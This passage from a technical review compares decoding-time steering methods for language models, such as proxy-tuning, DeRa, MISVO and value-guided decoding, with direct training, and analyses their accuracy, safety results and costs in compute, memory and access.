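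The closest evidence about harmless requests comes from prompts that the unsteered model already answered safely. On these, the other methods made responses less safe and less helpful, while the filter caused no significant drop in either. Any method can make a safe response worse, because changing one token means resampling the rest of the response. Einbinder and colleagues give three examples of safe responses that became unsafe after filtering. On a third dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, the filter stayed closer to the base model but had no advantage in balancing safety and helpfulness.

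They also added random noise to the predictions and found the filter safer than controlled decoding in 14 of 15 comparisons, three of which had no noise. This is weak evidence about robustness because they ran controlled decoding at a strength of 0.2. At that strength, the safest possible token gains at most 22% in odds over the least safe one, so noise could have little effect. The safety figures also depend on Llama 3.1 8B, which both labeled the training data and judged the results. It agreed with the researchers on 256 of 280 responses.

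### Penalizing large changes

*Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents MISVO, a method that steers every token but penalizes changes to the output distribution. MISVO adds a vector to the model's final hidden state, just before the output matrix converts it into logits. For each prompt, it samples a batch of responses, scores them, and adjusts the vectors to favor tokens from the better ones. It repeats this 16 or 32 times and returns the highest-scoring response from all rounds.

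The penalty approximates the KL divergence from the base model. At each token position, it is half the variance of the logit changes, weighted by the base model's probabilities. Adding the same number to every logit correctly gives a penalty of zero, because the probabilities don't change. But the approximation holds only for small changes, as Entesari and colleagues acknowledge, and the penalty can be far too small when steering boosts a junk token. If steering adds 15 to the logit of a token with a probability of one in a million, the token's probability rises to about 0.77. The true KL divergence is about 10, but the penalty is only 0.0001.

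On 100 everyday prompts with a 1.2-billion-parameter model, the penalty worked fairly well:

| Method | Reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 256 | 8.89 | – |
| MISVO | 9.60 | 47.5 |
| Same steering, no penalty | 9.31 | 162.2 |
| AISP, an earlier vector method | 9.28 | 303.9 |

MISVO moved the model less than a third as far as unpenalized steering did and got at least as much reward, but "minimally invasive" is a generous description. By the formula given earlier, best-of-256 has a KL divergence of at most about 4.5, a tenth of MISVO's. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Entesari and colleagues measured MISVO's divergence on text from the unsteered model.

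In larger tests, with four models of up to 14 billion parameters, MISVO's responses were about as varied and as relevant to their prompts as those from best-of-K, which suggests that steering did little obvious damage on ordinary requests. But the same reward model both steered and scored the responses to those requests, so over-optimization could have raised the scores without improving the responses. Programming problems are a better check because unit tests are harder to exploit. On these problems, MISVO beat best-of-K by 3.6 and 2.2 percentage points on two models and tied with it on the third.

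## Does decoding-time steering match training?

Steering a large model usually gives part of the benefit of training it, and occasionally all of it. In the best recent tests on math, a 32-billion-parameter model steered by a pair of 7-billion-parameter models scored about as well as a directly trained 14-billion-parameter model. Steering comes closest to training when it adjusts tone, safety or strength of alignment, and falls furthest behind on math and code.

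Fair comparisons between steering and training are rare because a study has to hold several things equal. The guide may have learned from more data than the trained model did, or the steered model may have moved further from its reference model or used more compute per response. Even recent studies use models from 2025 or earlier, so the gaps could be different for today's much stronger models.

### Retraining at a different strength

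DeRa has the easiest task, since it only has to match the same model trained with a different β. Liu and colleagues tested it using the same starting model, reward and training method for the mixtures and the retrained models.

They first trained T5-small with PPO on the length reward described earlier, which gave 0 to news summaries of 40 to 50 tokens and −1 to all others. The mixtures and the retrained models earned similar rewards at each strength, and their summaries had similar length distributions.

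The main test used human preferences about summaries of Reddit posts. Liu and colleagues trained T5-Large with a β of 0.1, then mixed it with its reference model at six values of λ from 0.5 to 10. They also retrained T5-Large at the β matching each λ, from 0.2 down to 0.01. PaLM 2 compared summaries of 1,000 posts, with the order of each pair shuffled. The win rates of the mixtures and the retrained models generally stayed close, even above λ = 1, where the theory gives more reason to expect errors. When they repeated the test with DPO, the two sets of win rates again rose and fell together.

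The match was weaker on another measure in the same study. Liu and colleagues checked how often each model gave a higher average log-probability per token to the summary that people had preferred. The mixtures and the retrained models agreed well at low λ, but the gap grew as λ increased. Unlike the win rates, which depend on what the models write, this measure depends on the probabilities they assign to text written by others. Two models can therefore write equally good summaries and still have quite different distributions.

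These results come from short summaries written by a model with fewer than a billion parameters. Token-level errors have more chances to matter in longer responses, and there is much less evidence on chat models. Liu and colleagues retrained Zephyr-7b only at λ = 0.5, the value they had chosen for math using DeRa. Retraining raised its score on grade-school math from 12.7 to 30.0, though the model had scored 36.5 before preference training. This supports the choice of λ, but they didn't report the mixture's own score on these problems, so the result can't show how closely the mixture matches the retrained model.

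### A small guide for a 70-billion-parameter model

Proxy-tuning has a harder task, because the guide is a tenth the size of the model it steers. This table compares it with direct training on Llama 2, using results from Liu and colleagues. The first five tests use Meta's chat models, and the two coding tests use Meta's Python models. Liu and colleagues trained the models for the last two rows themselves, using the same examples for each size, so those rows are the best controlled. Higher scores are better except for toxicity.

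| Test | 70B base | 7B trained | 13B trained | 70B steered by 7B pair | 70B trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended requests (AlpacaFarm) | 3.7 | 82.5 | 87.3 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| Grade-school math (GSM) | 9.6 | 23.0 | 32.4 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
| Toxic responses (ToxiGen) | 67.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 42.3 | 55.9 | 61.6 | 59.2 | 68.3 |
| TruthfulQA, open answers | 53.9 | 81.3 | 80.4 | 85.1 | 79.6 |
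| Programming (CodexEval) | 62.0 | 68.9 | 78.6 | 70.7 | 89.2 |
| Data science code (DS-1000) | 43.9 | 53.6 | 56.9 | 50.6 | 67.6 |
| Trivia, trained for the task | 45.2 | 55.8 | 59.5 | 62.7 | 63.1 |
| GSM, trained for the task | 9.6 | 40.6 | 51.0 | 53.9 | 67.9 |

The often-quoted result that proxy-tuning closes 88% of the gap is an average over the first five rows of the table. For each test, Liu and colleagues divided the improvement from steering by the improvement from direct training. Steering closed 97% of the gap on open-ended requests, 100% on toxicity and 121% on open TruthfulQA answers, but only 65% on the multiple-choice version and 53% on math. (The rounded scores in the table give an average of 87%.) Counting the 121% as 100% would lower the average to 83%.

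The average also includes gains that the small chat model achieves alone. By the same calculation, the 7-billion-parameter chat model closes 76% of the gap without the large model. On the toxicity test, for example, it never gives a toxic response, so the test can't show any benefit from adding 70 billion parameters. Steering the large model closes 88% of the gap, which is only 12 percentage points more than using the small model alone.

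A directly trained 13-billion-parameter model is a more useful comparison. The steered 70-billion-parameter model beat it on four tests, lost on four and tied on toxicity. On math with the chat models, their scores were almost identical. The steered model fell well behind on code.

On open-ended TruthfulQA questions, the steered model's answers were true 92.3% of the time, compared with 85.8% for the 70-billion-parameter chat model, and the two gave almost the same share of informative answers. Liu and colleagues suggest that direct training can damage a model's knowledge, while steering leaves its weights unchanged. That is plausible, but if steering had preserved much more knowledge, it should also have helped on the multiple-choice questions, where the chat model scored nine points higher. The steered model's lead on open-ended questions may have more to do with how the two models phrase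 their answers.

Liu and colleagues also compared steering with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's weights and trains small matrices added to its layers. With the 70-billion-parameter model, LoRA scored 75.3 on trivia and 63.0 on math, well ahead of steering on both. With the 13-billion-parameter model, LoRA scored higher than steering on trivia (66.0 to 55.9) but lower on math (32.4 to 43.9). They think LoRA does better when the answers resemble what the model already writes, as short trivia answers do, than when they follow an unusual format, as the math solutions do.

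On trivia, steering closed 98% of the gap to full training but 58% of the gap to LoRA, which scored higher. Full training didn't always produce the best model that training could, so steering can match it and still fall short of what training can achieve.

### Reasoning models

Llama 2 is a 2023 model, and developers now often train models mainly to improve their reasoning. RAST steers with the change that reinforcement learning makes to a small model. It provides the strongest comparison between steering and training because directly trained models exist at every size.

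Ouyang and colleagues report percentages of the gap closed, which again leave out how well the guide performs alone. This table shows the average score on the study's six math tests and the total number of parameters that must run for each token.

| Model | Parameters run (billions) | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| RL-trained 7B | 7 | 50.9 |
| RL-trained 14B | 14 | 53.5 |
| RL-trained 32B | 32 | 58.8 |
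| 14B steered by 7B pair | 28 | 52.0 |
| 32B steered by 1.5B pair | 35 | 49.3 |
| 32B steered by 7B pair | 46 | 53.7 |
| 32B steered by 14B pair | 60 | 56.2 |

Steered by the 7-billion-parameter pair, the 32-billion-parameter model did no better than the trained 14-billion-parameter model, which is less than a third of the combined size of the steered model and the pair. Steered by the 1.5-billion-parameter pair, it did slightly worse than the trained 7-billion-parameter model, although mismatched prompts probably hurt that pair. The 14-billion-parameter pair makes the best case for steering. Someone who has already trained a model of that size can gain another 2.7 points by using it to steer the 32-billion-parameter model, about half of what they would gain by training the larger model directly.

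Steering looks better when a model can try each problem several times. On all six tests, the 32-billion-parameter model steered by the 14-billion-parameter pair was at least as likely as the RL-trained model to find a correct solution, given enough attempts. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that combining models makes the solutions more varied, whereas earlier studies found that reinforcement learning can make them less varied. This is an advantage if a program can check the answers, as it often can in math and coding, but otherwise someone has to work out which attempt is right.

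The steered model scores similarly to the RL-trained model, but it seems to reach many of the same answers through different reasoning. On the RL-trained model's own solutions, the steered model's top choice matched the next token 96.4% of the time, compared with 95.2% for the base model. Steering therefore removed only about a quarter of the base model's disagreements.

Zhang and colleagues compared their steered Qwen2.5-32B with two models of the same size that other developers had fully trained to write long solutions. DeepSeek trained one on 800,000 examples of R1's reasoning. The other, s1.1-32B, was trained on 1,000 examples.

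| Test | 1.5B guide | 32B base | 32B steered | s1.1-32B | R1-trained 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 16.2 | 14.6 | 22.5 | 32.9 | 45.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 18.8 | 8.3 | 19.2 | 25.4 | 35.0 |
| AMC 2023 | 51.2 | 57.2 | 62.2 | 70.0 | 76.9 |
| MATH, hardest level | 47.5 | 44.7 | 55.3 | 72.2 | 72.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 28.9 | 36.9 | 41.8 | 51.9 | 55.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | 36.2 | 48.3 | 54.1 | 58.0 | 75.4 |

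Steering closed 45% of the average gap to s1.1-32B, compared with 30% for the R1-trained model. Zhang and colleagues reasonably present this as a large gain for a method that doesn't train the large model. But s1.1-32B beat steering on all six tests after training on just 1,000 examples. For anyone who can train the large model, a small, well-chosen dataset looks like a better option than steering it with a small model. The true gap may also be wider, because the study limited solutions to 8,192 tokens. That limit probably hurt the fully trained models most, since they tend to write the longest solutions.

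Zhang and colleagues also tried to improve the guide by training it with DPO on 10,000 pairs of solutions. In some pairs the large model was right and the guide wrong, and in others the reverse. This raised the average over the six tests from 42.5 to 43.5, but the score on code fell, probably because all the training problems were in math. Zhang and colleagues then tried six other ways of training the guide and tested each on AMC 2023, where steering with the original guide had scored 62.2. All six scored lower, between 44.7 and 60.9. More training doesn't reliably make the guide better at steering, even when it makes the guide better at solving problems alone.

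Zhang and colleagues then steered the R1-trained 32-billion-parameter model with a pair of 1.5-billion-parameter models, one from before further reinforcement learning and one from after. The further training had raised the small model's scores by 13.8 points on AIME 2024 and 5.0 on AIME 2025. Steering raised the large model's scores by 1.7 and 2.9 points, which is only four and seven more correct answers out of 240. They describe this as emulating reinforcement learning, but they had no 32-billion-parameter model with the same further training to compare it with, so we can't tell how much of that training's benefit steering reproduced.

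### Value functions against preference training

Steering with a value function has performed better against training, though mostly on a different kind of task. The developers of blockwise control compared it in 2024 with versions of PaLM 2-XXS trained with PPO, DPO and IPO, a variant of DPO designed to reduce overfitting. They trained each version at several penalty strengths and compared the reward each method gained at the same KL divergence.

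When the reward was response length, both tokenwise and blockwise control beat all the trained models at equal KL. On helpfulness and harmlessness, blockwise control did much better than PPO and IPO, while tokenwise control improved little on them. Blockwise control also beat IPO on summaries, but best-of-K did better still on both tasks.

Other researchers have also found that best-of-K outperforms PPO, and theory gives some reason to expect this. There is an argument that best-of-K comes close to the optimum that RLHF aims for, while a real training run often stops well short of it. At equal KL, however, these decoding-time methods use more compute, because they write several drafts and discard most of them, whereas a trained model writes only one response.

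A fairer test gives the trained model the same number of drafts. With 4, 8 or 16 drafts, blockwise control on the untrained model still gave a better trade-off between length and KL divergence than choosing the best of the DPO model's responses. However, length is an unusually easy reward to predict. On helpfulness and harmlessness, applying blockwise control to the DPO model gave the best overall trade-off, with about half of the KL coming from training and half from selection.

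In *Iterative Value Function Optimization for Guided Decoding*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison with a newer model. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on good responses from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, then tried to improve it by steering or by further training. Their own scorer, IVO, learns from four responses to each prompt instead of one, then trains again on responses from the steered model. GPT-4 compared each method's responses to 300 prompts with those of the fine-tuned model.

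| Method | Type | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| FUDGE | Steering | 64.9 |
| IPO | Training | 66.6 |
| Value augmented sampling | Steering | 68.5 |
| DPO | Training | 72.5 |
| IVO | Steering | 77.5 |

IVO beat DPO by five points, or about 15 prompts, so some of its lead could be due to chance. It also learned from more responses per prompt than DPO, which used only two. At equal KL, IVO's average reward was only slightly higher, at about 1.75 against a peak of about 1.65 for DPO. The two older steering methods both did worse than DPO. Whether steering matches preference training seems to depend mainly on how good the scorer is.

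In the same study, Liu and colleagues tested safety by attacking two versions of Llama 3 8B with 200 harmful questions disguised to get past a model's safeguards. The standard version, which has had safety training, responded safely 92.9% of the time, and an uncensored version did so 65.3% of the time. Steering raised the uncensored version to 86.2%, closing about three-quarters of the gap. The scorer had an advantage because it had trained on 4,800 questions from the same collection of attacks. Even with that advantage, steering didn't fully replace safety training. The highest rate, 97.5%, came from steering the standard version.

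Reward models that rate individual tokens have performed about as well as DPO. In Shen and colleagues' tests, GenARM's lead over DPO was small enough to be due to chance, and LLMdoctor's larger lead nearly disappeared with a 70-billion-parameter model. These comparisons all measure which answer a judge prefers, so they provide little evidence about whether a reward model could enable a model to solve problems that it usually gets wrong.

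Steering can also improve a model that has already had preference training, using only that model and its earlier version. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) treats a DPO-trained model as a reward for each token and reports consistent improvements across several datasets and model families. Results with PPO-trained models were mixed, which the paper attributes to PPO not preserving the gap in probabilities that the method relies on. In theory, any model that reaches the optimum of the RLHF objective should provide a good signal, whichever algorithm trained it, so the mixed results are another sign that real training runs can end up far from that optimum.

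### Retraining for a mix of objectives

MOD's developers compared it with two methods that train a separate model for each mix of rewards. Multi-objective RLHF (MORLHF) uses PPO to train on the weighted total of the rewards, and MODPO adapts DPO to do the same. All the methods started from the same models and used the same training settings as the single-objective models.

The results were mixed. With Llama-2 7B and rewards for the quality and faithfulness of summaries, MOD's trade-off curve was generally above MORLHF's. MOD did worse than MORLHF when the rewards were harmlessness and humor, and slightly worse than MODPO on a safety task with Alpaca-7B.

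A mixture can beat a model trained for exactly the right mix, even though it is meant to imitate that model. Training for the mix may have stopped short of its optimum, or MOD may have got its extra reward by moving further from the reference model. The developers couldn't measure MOD's KL divergence, because it always picks the most probable token and so doesn't define a distribution to sample from. They instead published examples of its output to show that the text remained sensible. Because the models weren't compared at equal KL, the result on summaries is only moderate evidence that mixing works as well as retraining, and all of these models are now old.

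### A test by another group

Most of these numbers come from researchers testing their own methods, but Gan, Li and Luo (2026) reran another group's method, NUDGING, in *To Intervene or Not* before proposing a replacement. NUDGING lets a base model write until the probability of its top token falls below a threshold, 40% in this test, then takes the next token from a small aligned model. Gan and colleagues tested it with nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The base models had 8 or 9 billion parameters, and the small aligned models had between 1 and 1.7 billion.

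On 100 grade-school math questions, the steered models scored between 27% and 67%, while the aligned versions of the same base models scored 86% and 87%. On TruthfulQA, the steered models scored between 40% and 51%, and the aligned ones scored 67% and 70%. In a wider set of tests, some pairs of base model and guide did worse than the base model alone. The choice of guide made a large difference, with Llama 3.1 8B scoring 27% on math with a Qwen guide and 59% with a Gemma guide.

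NUDGING doesn't subtract an anti-expert, so it also copies the small model's weaknesses. These results are therefore probably worse than proxy-tuning would get with the same models, but they are still a reason not to assume that a guide that worked with one model will work with another. Pairs in which the guide supplied more than about 20% of the tokens tended to do worst. Gan and colleagues think this happens because a bad suggestion leaves the base model less certain about what comes next, which triggers the guide again.

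Capping the guide's share at 15% lowered the math scores further because it removed good suggestions along with bad ones. The replacement, BlendIn, averages the two models' probabilities and gives more weight to whichever model is more confident. It gained up to four points on the 100 math questions. For the three pairs tested on the full set, BlendIn and NUDGING both scored 29%, 50% and 59%.

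## Costs in time, memory and access

Steering lets the developer avoid a long training run on the large model, but it adds computing to every response. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model steered by two small models, the extra computing cancels the saving after about three thousand to two million responses, depending on the training data and the length of the answers. Access can be a harder limit than time or memory, because steering is impossible if the company that owns a model doesn't release its logits.

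### What runs for each token

To produce a token, a program runs the text through each model once, which is called a forward pass. Each model also keeps an attention cache of intermediate results for earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to process them again. This table shows what some of the methods need. "Large" means the size of the model that the developer wants to align.

| Method | Forward passes per output token | Weights in memory | Caches |
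|---|---|---|---|
| One trained, distilled or merged model | 1 large | 1 large | 1 large |
| DeRa | 2 large | 2 large | 2 large |
| MOD with three objectives | 3 large | 3 large | 3 large |
| Proxy-tuning | 1 large, 2 small | 1 large, 2 small | 1 large, 2 small |
| GenARM | 1 large, 1 reward model | 1 large, 1 reward model | 1 large, 1 reward model |
| ARGS with 10 candidates | 1 large, 10 reward model | 1 large, 1 reward model | 1 large, 1 reward model |
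| Blockwise control, K = 6 | 6 large, plus scoring | 1 large, 1 scorer | 6 drafts that share earlier text |

Doubling the memory, as DeRa does, can make a method impractical for very large models. In one experiment, Mitchell and colleagues needed both the base and chat versions of Falcon-180B. At 16 bits (2 bytes) per parameter, the two sets of weights take 720 GB, more than their eight A100 GPUs could hold, so they stored each parameter in 8 bits.

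A small expert and anti-expert add relatively little memory to a large model. A 70-billion-parameter model takes 140 GB at 16 bits, and two 7-billion-parameter models add 28 GB. That increases the total by only 20%, to 168 GB, but the weights no longer fit on two 80 GB GPUs. Adding the same pair to a 13-billion-parameter model raises the total from 26 GB to 54 GB.

Each model also needs memory for a cache, which stores lists of numbers called keys and values for every token at every layer. Llama-2 7B has 32 layers, each with 32 keys and 32 values of 128 numbers per token. At 2 bytes per number, its cache grows by 2 × 32 × 32 × 128 × 2 = 524,288 bytes per token, or about 0.52 MB. Llama-2 70B has 80 layers but only eight keys and eight values per layer, because its attention heads share them in groups. Its cache grows by 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes per token, or about 0.33 MB. Two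 7B models steering a 70B model therefore need about three times as much cache memory as the 70B model itself.

This limits how many people a server can handle at once. The next table shows how many conversations of 4,096 tokens would fit on four 80 GB GPUs, ignoring the memory the models need for other calculations.

| Models | Weights (GB) | Cache per conversation (GB) | Conversations that fit |
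|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B alone | 140 | 1.34 | 134 |
| Llama-2 70B and two 7B models | 168 | 5.64 | 27 |
| Llama 3.1 70B and two 8B models | 172 | 2.42 | 61 |

The small Llama 3.1 models also share keys and values across attention heads, so they add less to the memory each conversation needs. Even so, the steered model can keep fewer than half as many conversations in memory as the large model alone.

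### How much slower steering is

In the proxy-tuning study, Liu and colleagues timed steered Llama 2 models against directly trained ones of the same size. They generated 100 responses in each setting, one at a time, running the three models that proxy-tuning combines one after another. The 13-billion-parameter models ran on one A100 GPU and the 70-billion-parameter models on five. These are the average times in seconds.

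| Prompt and response length (tokens) | 13B trained | 13B steered | 70B trained | 70B steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 512 | 16.4 | 41.6 | 55.7 | 88.2 |
| 512 and 8 | 0.33 | 0.76 | 1.26 | 1.79 |
| 8 and 8 | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 1.40 |

Generating long responses took 2.5 times as long with steering for the 13-billion-parameter model and 1.6 times as long for the 70-billion-parameter model. These slowdowns are larger than the increases in total parameters, which are about 2.1 and 1.2 times. The number of layers may explain the difference, because layers have to run in order and even a small one takes some time. Adding two 7-billion-parameter models increases the number of layers from 40 to 104 (2.6 times) for the 13-billion-parameter model and from 80 to 144 (1.8 times) for the 70-billion-parameter model.

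The three models don't depend on one another until the program adds their logits, so they can also run at the same time on separate GPUs. In a pilot test, Liu and colleagues used three GPUs this way and got about the same speed as a trained model running on one. Each response still uses about three times as much GPU time as one from the trained model.

### When training would have been cheaper

The same study's figures allow a rough break-even calculation. Liu and colleagues fully fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter expert on trivia questions in 30 hours and 11 minutes on four A100s. Training the 70-billion-parameter model with LoRA on the same hardware took 459 hours and 6 minutes. Steering saves about 429 hours of training on four GPUs, or 6.2 million GPU-seconds.

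Each 512-token response from the steered model takes 32.4 seconds longer on five GPUs, or 162 GPU-seconds. After about 38,000 responses, this extra time equals the 6.2 million GPU-seconds needed for training. A service that gets one request per second would reach that number in less than 11 hours, and from then on training would have used less GPU time.

The break-even point depends heavily on the task. Liu and colleagues' dataset of grade-school math problems is much smaller, so training took 2 hours and 35 minutes for the small model and 39 hours and 20 minutes for the large one. With 512-token responses, steering would use up the compute saved in training after about 3,300 responses. Trivia answers are much shorter. At eight tokens each, steering adds 2.7 GPU-seconds per answer, and the break-even point for the trivia model rises to about 2.3 million answers.

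These figures come from a server that handles one request at a time, which is unrealistic for a busy service. A GPU generating a single response spends most of its time reading weights from memory. A server that processes many requests together reads the weights once for all of them, so each response takes much less GPU time. If batching cut the GPU time per response by a factor of ten, with or without steering, the break-even point would rise from 38,000 responses to 380,000. But the extra caches also limit how many requests the steered model can process together, which would lower the break-even point again. The 38,000 figure is therefore only a rough guide.

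The calculation also assumes that the developer could train the large model, which takes far more memory than running it. For full fine-tuning, Liu and colleagues trained the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models on four A100s, but used 256 TPU chips for the 70-billion-parameter one. LoRA reduces the memory needed for training, and in their tests the LoRA version of the large model answered more questions correctly than the steered one. For someone who has the weights, the hardware and a single task with heavy traffic, training seems better than steering.

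Steering makes more sense when each strength or mix gets little use, because the break-even point of 38,000 requests applies to each one separately. Someone who sends 20 requests a day would take more than five years to reach it.

### Letting the small model write a draft

Speculative decoding makes generation faster without changing the output. A large model is slow mainly because it produces one token at a time, but it can check several tokens in a single pass if they are already written. So a small model quickly drafts the next few tokens, the large model checks them together, and the program keeps the drafted tokens before the first one that the large model would have chosen differently.

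A steered model already includes a small model that can write drafts. In Mitchell and colleagues' version, the small chat model writes the draft, and the large and small base models then each process the whole draft in one pass. The program computes the steered distribution at every position, samples from these distributions with fixed random seeds, and compares the results with the draft. This works because the chat model alone usually makes the same choice as the steered model. In an answer about the calories in a cup of cauliflower, the two differed sharply at only a few tokens, including a number in the calorie count.

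The table shows the speed of Llama-2 70B steered by the 7-billion-parameter chat and base models, in tokens per second.

| Draft length (tokens) | Everyday requests | "Explain Like I'm Five" questions |
|---|---|---|
| No drafting | 6.0 | 6.1 |
| 2 | 9.2 | 9.5 |
| 4 | 12.5 | 13.2 |
| 8 | 13.8 | 15.1 |
| 16 | 12.1 | 14.2 |

Drafts of eight tokens worked best, because the later tokens of a long draft are more likely to be discarded. If each drafted token has a 90% chance of being right, a draft of eight contains 5.1 usable tokens on average and a draft of 16 contains 7.3. The longer draft takes twice as long to write but yields only 43% more text.

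At its best, drafting made steering about 2.3 times as fast on everyday requests and 2.5 times as fast on the forum questions. This more than offsets the 1.6-times slowdown that Liu and colleagues measured for a model of this size, so a steered model with drafting should be faster than a trained model without it. But the trained model can also use speculative decoding, with its own small chat model writing the drafts, and steering is still slower when both use the technique. Drafting doesn't save any memory, and it needs spare computing power to check tokens that may be discarded, which a server busy with many requests has less of.

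### Sharing weights between models

A mixture needs less memory when its models share most of their weights. If a developer aligns a model with LoRA, the training changes only an adapter, a set of matrices added to the original network. The network produces the aligned model's logits with the adapter and the reference model's logits without it, so memory has to hold only one copy of the original weights.

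In their LoRA experiments, Liu and colleagues used adapters of rank 64, the width of the small matrices. Adapting every attention and feed-forward matrix in Llama-2 70B at that rank would add about 830 million parameters, or 1.7 GB. DeRa would then need about 142 GB for weights instead of 280 GB, and MOD with three objectives and three adapters would need about 145 GB instead of 420 GB. A small expert and anti-expert can share weights in the same way, which would cut proxy-tuning's extra memory from 28 GB to about 14 GB.

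The program still has to run the network once with the adapter and once without it, but it can batch the two runs and read the shared weights only once. Each run needs its own cache, because the adapter changes the keys and values in almost every layer. This only works if the aligned model was trained with an adapter, so it doesn't help with published chat models whose weights have all changed.

### Steering only where it matters

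Alignment changes the model's top choice at a minority of tokens, so running the guide at every token is mostly wasted work. Avoiding that work requires finding those tokens without running the guide. The base model's uncertainty is a good sign of where they are, and checking it takes almost no extra computation because the program already has the base model's probabilities.

In *Nudging*, Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024) had large aligned models answer questions, then checked how the base versions of those models ranked each token. They counted a token as related to alignment if it wasn't among the base model's top three choices. For Llama-2 70B on grade-school math, more than 80% of these tokens came at positions where the base model gave its top choice a probability below 0.5, though only 11% of all positions were below that threshold.

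On the same math problems, the large Llama chat model's choice at those positions was among the small aligned model's top three 82.6% of the time. Agreement fell to 69.7% on open-ended requests, and for the OLMo models it was below 50% on all three sets of questions. A small aligned model is therefore a fair substitute for a large one only in some model families.

In the method that Gan and colleagues reran, the small aligned model supplies the next word whenever the base model is unsure, which amounts to about 10% of the tokens. Before each contribution, it has to process whatever the base model has generated since its last turn, which it can do in one pass. With caching, Llama-2 70B ran at 87% of its normal speed when guided by the 7-billion-parameter chat model, so a response took about 15% longer. The method uses no anti-expert, so the weights take up 154 GB, compared with 168 GB for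 proxy-tuning.

Fei and colleagues also report that their method was 18.6 times as fast as proxy-tuning when both ran through API calls without caches, taking 286 seconds for 100 math problems compared with 5,330. This overstates the advantage in normal use, because without caches the models had to reread the text at every call, and proxy-tuning makes calls at every token. Judging from the slowdowns of 15% and 58% that the two groups measured with a 70-billion-parameter model, the advantage is closer to 1.4 times.

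In the paper's tests, this method matched large aligned models surprisingly well while using fewer resources. The scores below are averages over 11 benchmarks of math, reasoning and general knowledge.

| Large base and small aligned models | Base alone | Small aligned alone | Combined | Large aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B and 7B | 33.8 | 42.5 | 57.9 | 56.7 |
| Gemma-2 27B and 2B | 12.4 | 55.7 | 70.3 | 74.4 |
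| OLMo 7B and 1B | 28.9 | 31.3 | 40.8 | 39.2 |

The combined Llama model beat the trained one with help from an odd task that describes people flipping a coin or leaving it alone and asks how it ends up. The large chat model tended to reply that the chance of tails was 50%, and it scored 38.3%, while the combined model scored 57.4%. On a sample of 200 questions from each benchmark, the method also beat proxy-tuning in all three model families, by 4.8 to 9.7 points. However, Gan and colleagues found much larger gaps between steered and trained models among newer models, so these results may depend on the older models or on the choice of guide.

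Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to value functions in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*. They use a value model to score each of the base model's ten most likely tokens. When the value model is as large as the base model, scoring at every token takes about ten times as much computation as ordinary generation. So they run the value model only where the base model's entropy is high, meaning that its probability is spread over several tokens. The best entropy threshold was usually around 1.0, roughly as uncertain as a choice among three equally likely tokens.

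Steering about 20% of tokens reduced the computation needed for scoring to about twice that of ordinary generation, and in most settings it worked as well as picking the best of eight complete responses. Steering between 20% and 80% of tokens gave the best results, and steering more sometimes made the responses worse. Steering the same number of randomly chosen tokens worked less well. Steering only the start of a response was competitive on harmful requests but did worse on ordinary ones.

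How well this compares with training depends on the base model. These are average scores from a separate reward model on AlpacaEval's everyday requests.

| Model | Base | All tokens steered | Some tokens steered | Officially aligned version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 2.55 | 4.16 | 6.20 | 4.20 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.39 | 9.70 | 11.07 | 10.06 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −12.50 | 1.54 | 1.37 | 11.06 |

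With selective steering, both Qwen models outperformed their aligned versions. The Llama base model often repeated itself or copied the prompt, and steering only partly made up for that. For all three models, steering only some tokens worked about as well as steering all of them, or better, so it required less computation with little or no loss in performance.

Hu and colleagues also measured running times, but only for their method combined with best-of-K. At equal quality, adding selective steering to best-of-K cut the time from 85.4 seconds to 9.1 for Qwen3 4B and from 51.5 to 2.7 for Llama 3.2 3B, because it needed far fewer drafts. Memory use roughly doubled, from 8.6 GB to 19.7 GB for Qwen. These speed-ups are relative to best-of-K alone, which is slow, and don't mean that steering is faster than generating a single ordinary response.

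### Accepting or rejecting one segment at a time

ARGS uses a lot of compute to score candidates for every token, and best-of-K uses a lot to generate complete responses that it then discards. *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* takes an intermediate approach and scores segments, which end where the base model becomes uncertain or after a fixed limit, such as 32 tokens.

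The program always keeps a segment if the text so far scores above a threshold τ. Otherwise it keeps the segment with probability

exp((reward − τ) / β)

and has the base model write another if the segment fails. With β = 0.5, for example, a segment whose reward falls 0.5 below the threshold has a 37% chance of staying. The threshold rises as the response gets longer, because longer texts tend to score higher. It also starts a little above the score of the prompt alone, to be stricter about the opening. A higher target reward leads to more rejected segments, so the developer can trade speed for quality.

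Rejecting text early reduces the amount of sampling needed. Suppose a good response needs ten good segments in a row, and the base model writes a good segment a quarter of the time. Sampling complete responses would take about a million attempts to get a good one. A program that checks each segment and retries until it is good needs four attempts per segment on average, or 40 in all. Blockwise control can use a smaller K for much the same reason.

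The method took about 70% less decoding time than earlier decoding-time alignment methods. The base model still generates some text that the program discards, so decoding is still slower than with a single trained model.

### What the developer needs access to

Mixing logits requires models with the same vocabulary and access to the logits for all of it. Faster hardware doesn't remove either requirement. Methods that choose among pieces of text have looser requirements.

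| Method | What it needs from the large model |
|---|---|
| DeRa, MOD, proxy-tuning | Logits for the whole vocabulary at every token |
| Nudging | The probability of the top token, and continuation of partial text |
| Blockwise control, weak-to-strong search | Continuation of partial text |
| Best-of-K | Complete responses |

Models from the same family usually share a vocabulary, as do models built on them, which is why a Python expert based on Llama 2 could steer an ordinary Llama 2 model. A new generation often has a new vocabulary, so a guide model made for the old one can't steer it directly. Liu and colleagues note that even some closed models, such as GPT-4, have a public tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens). Someone could use it to build small models with a matching vocabulary, but would have to train them from scratch or adapt existing ones.

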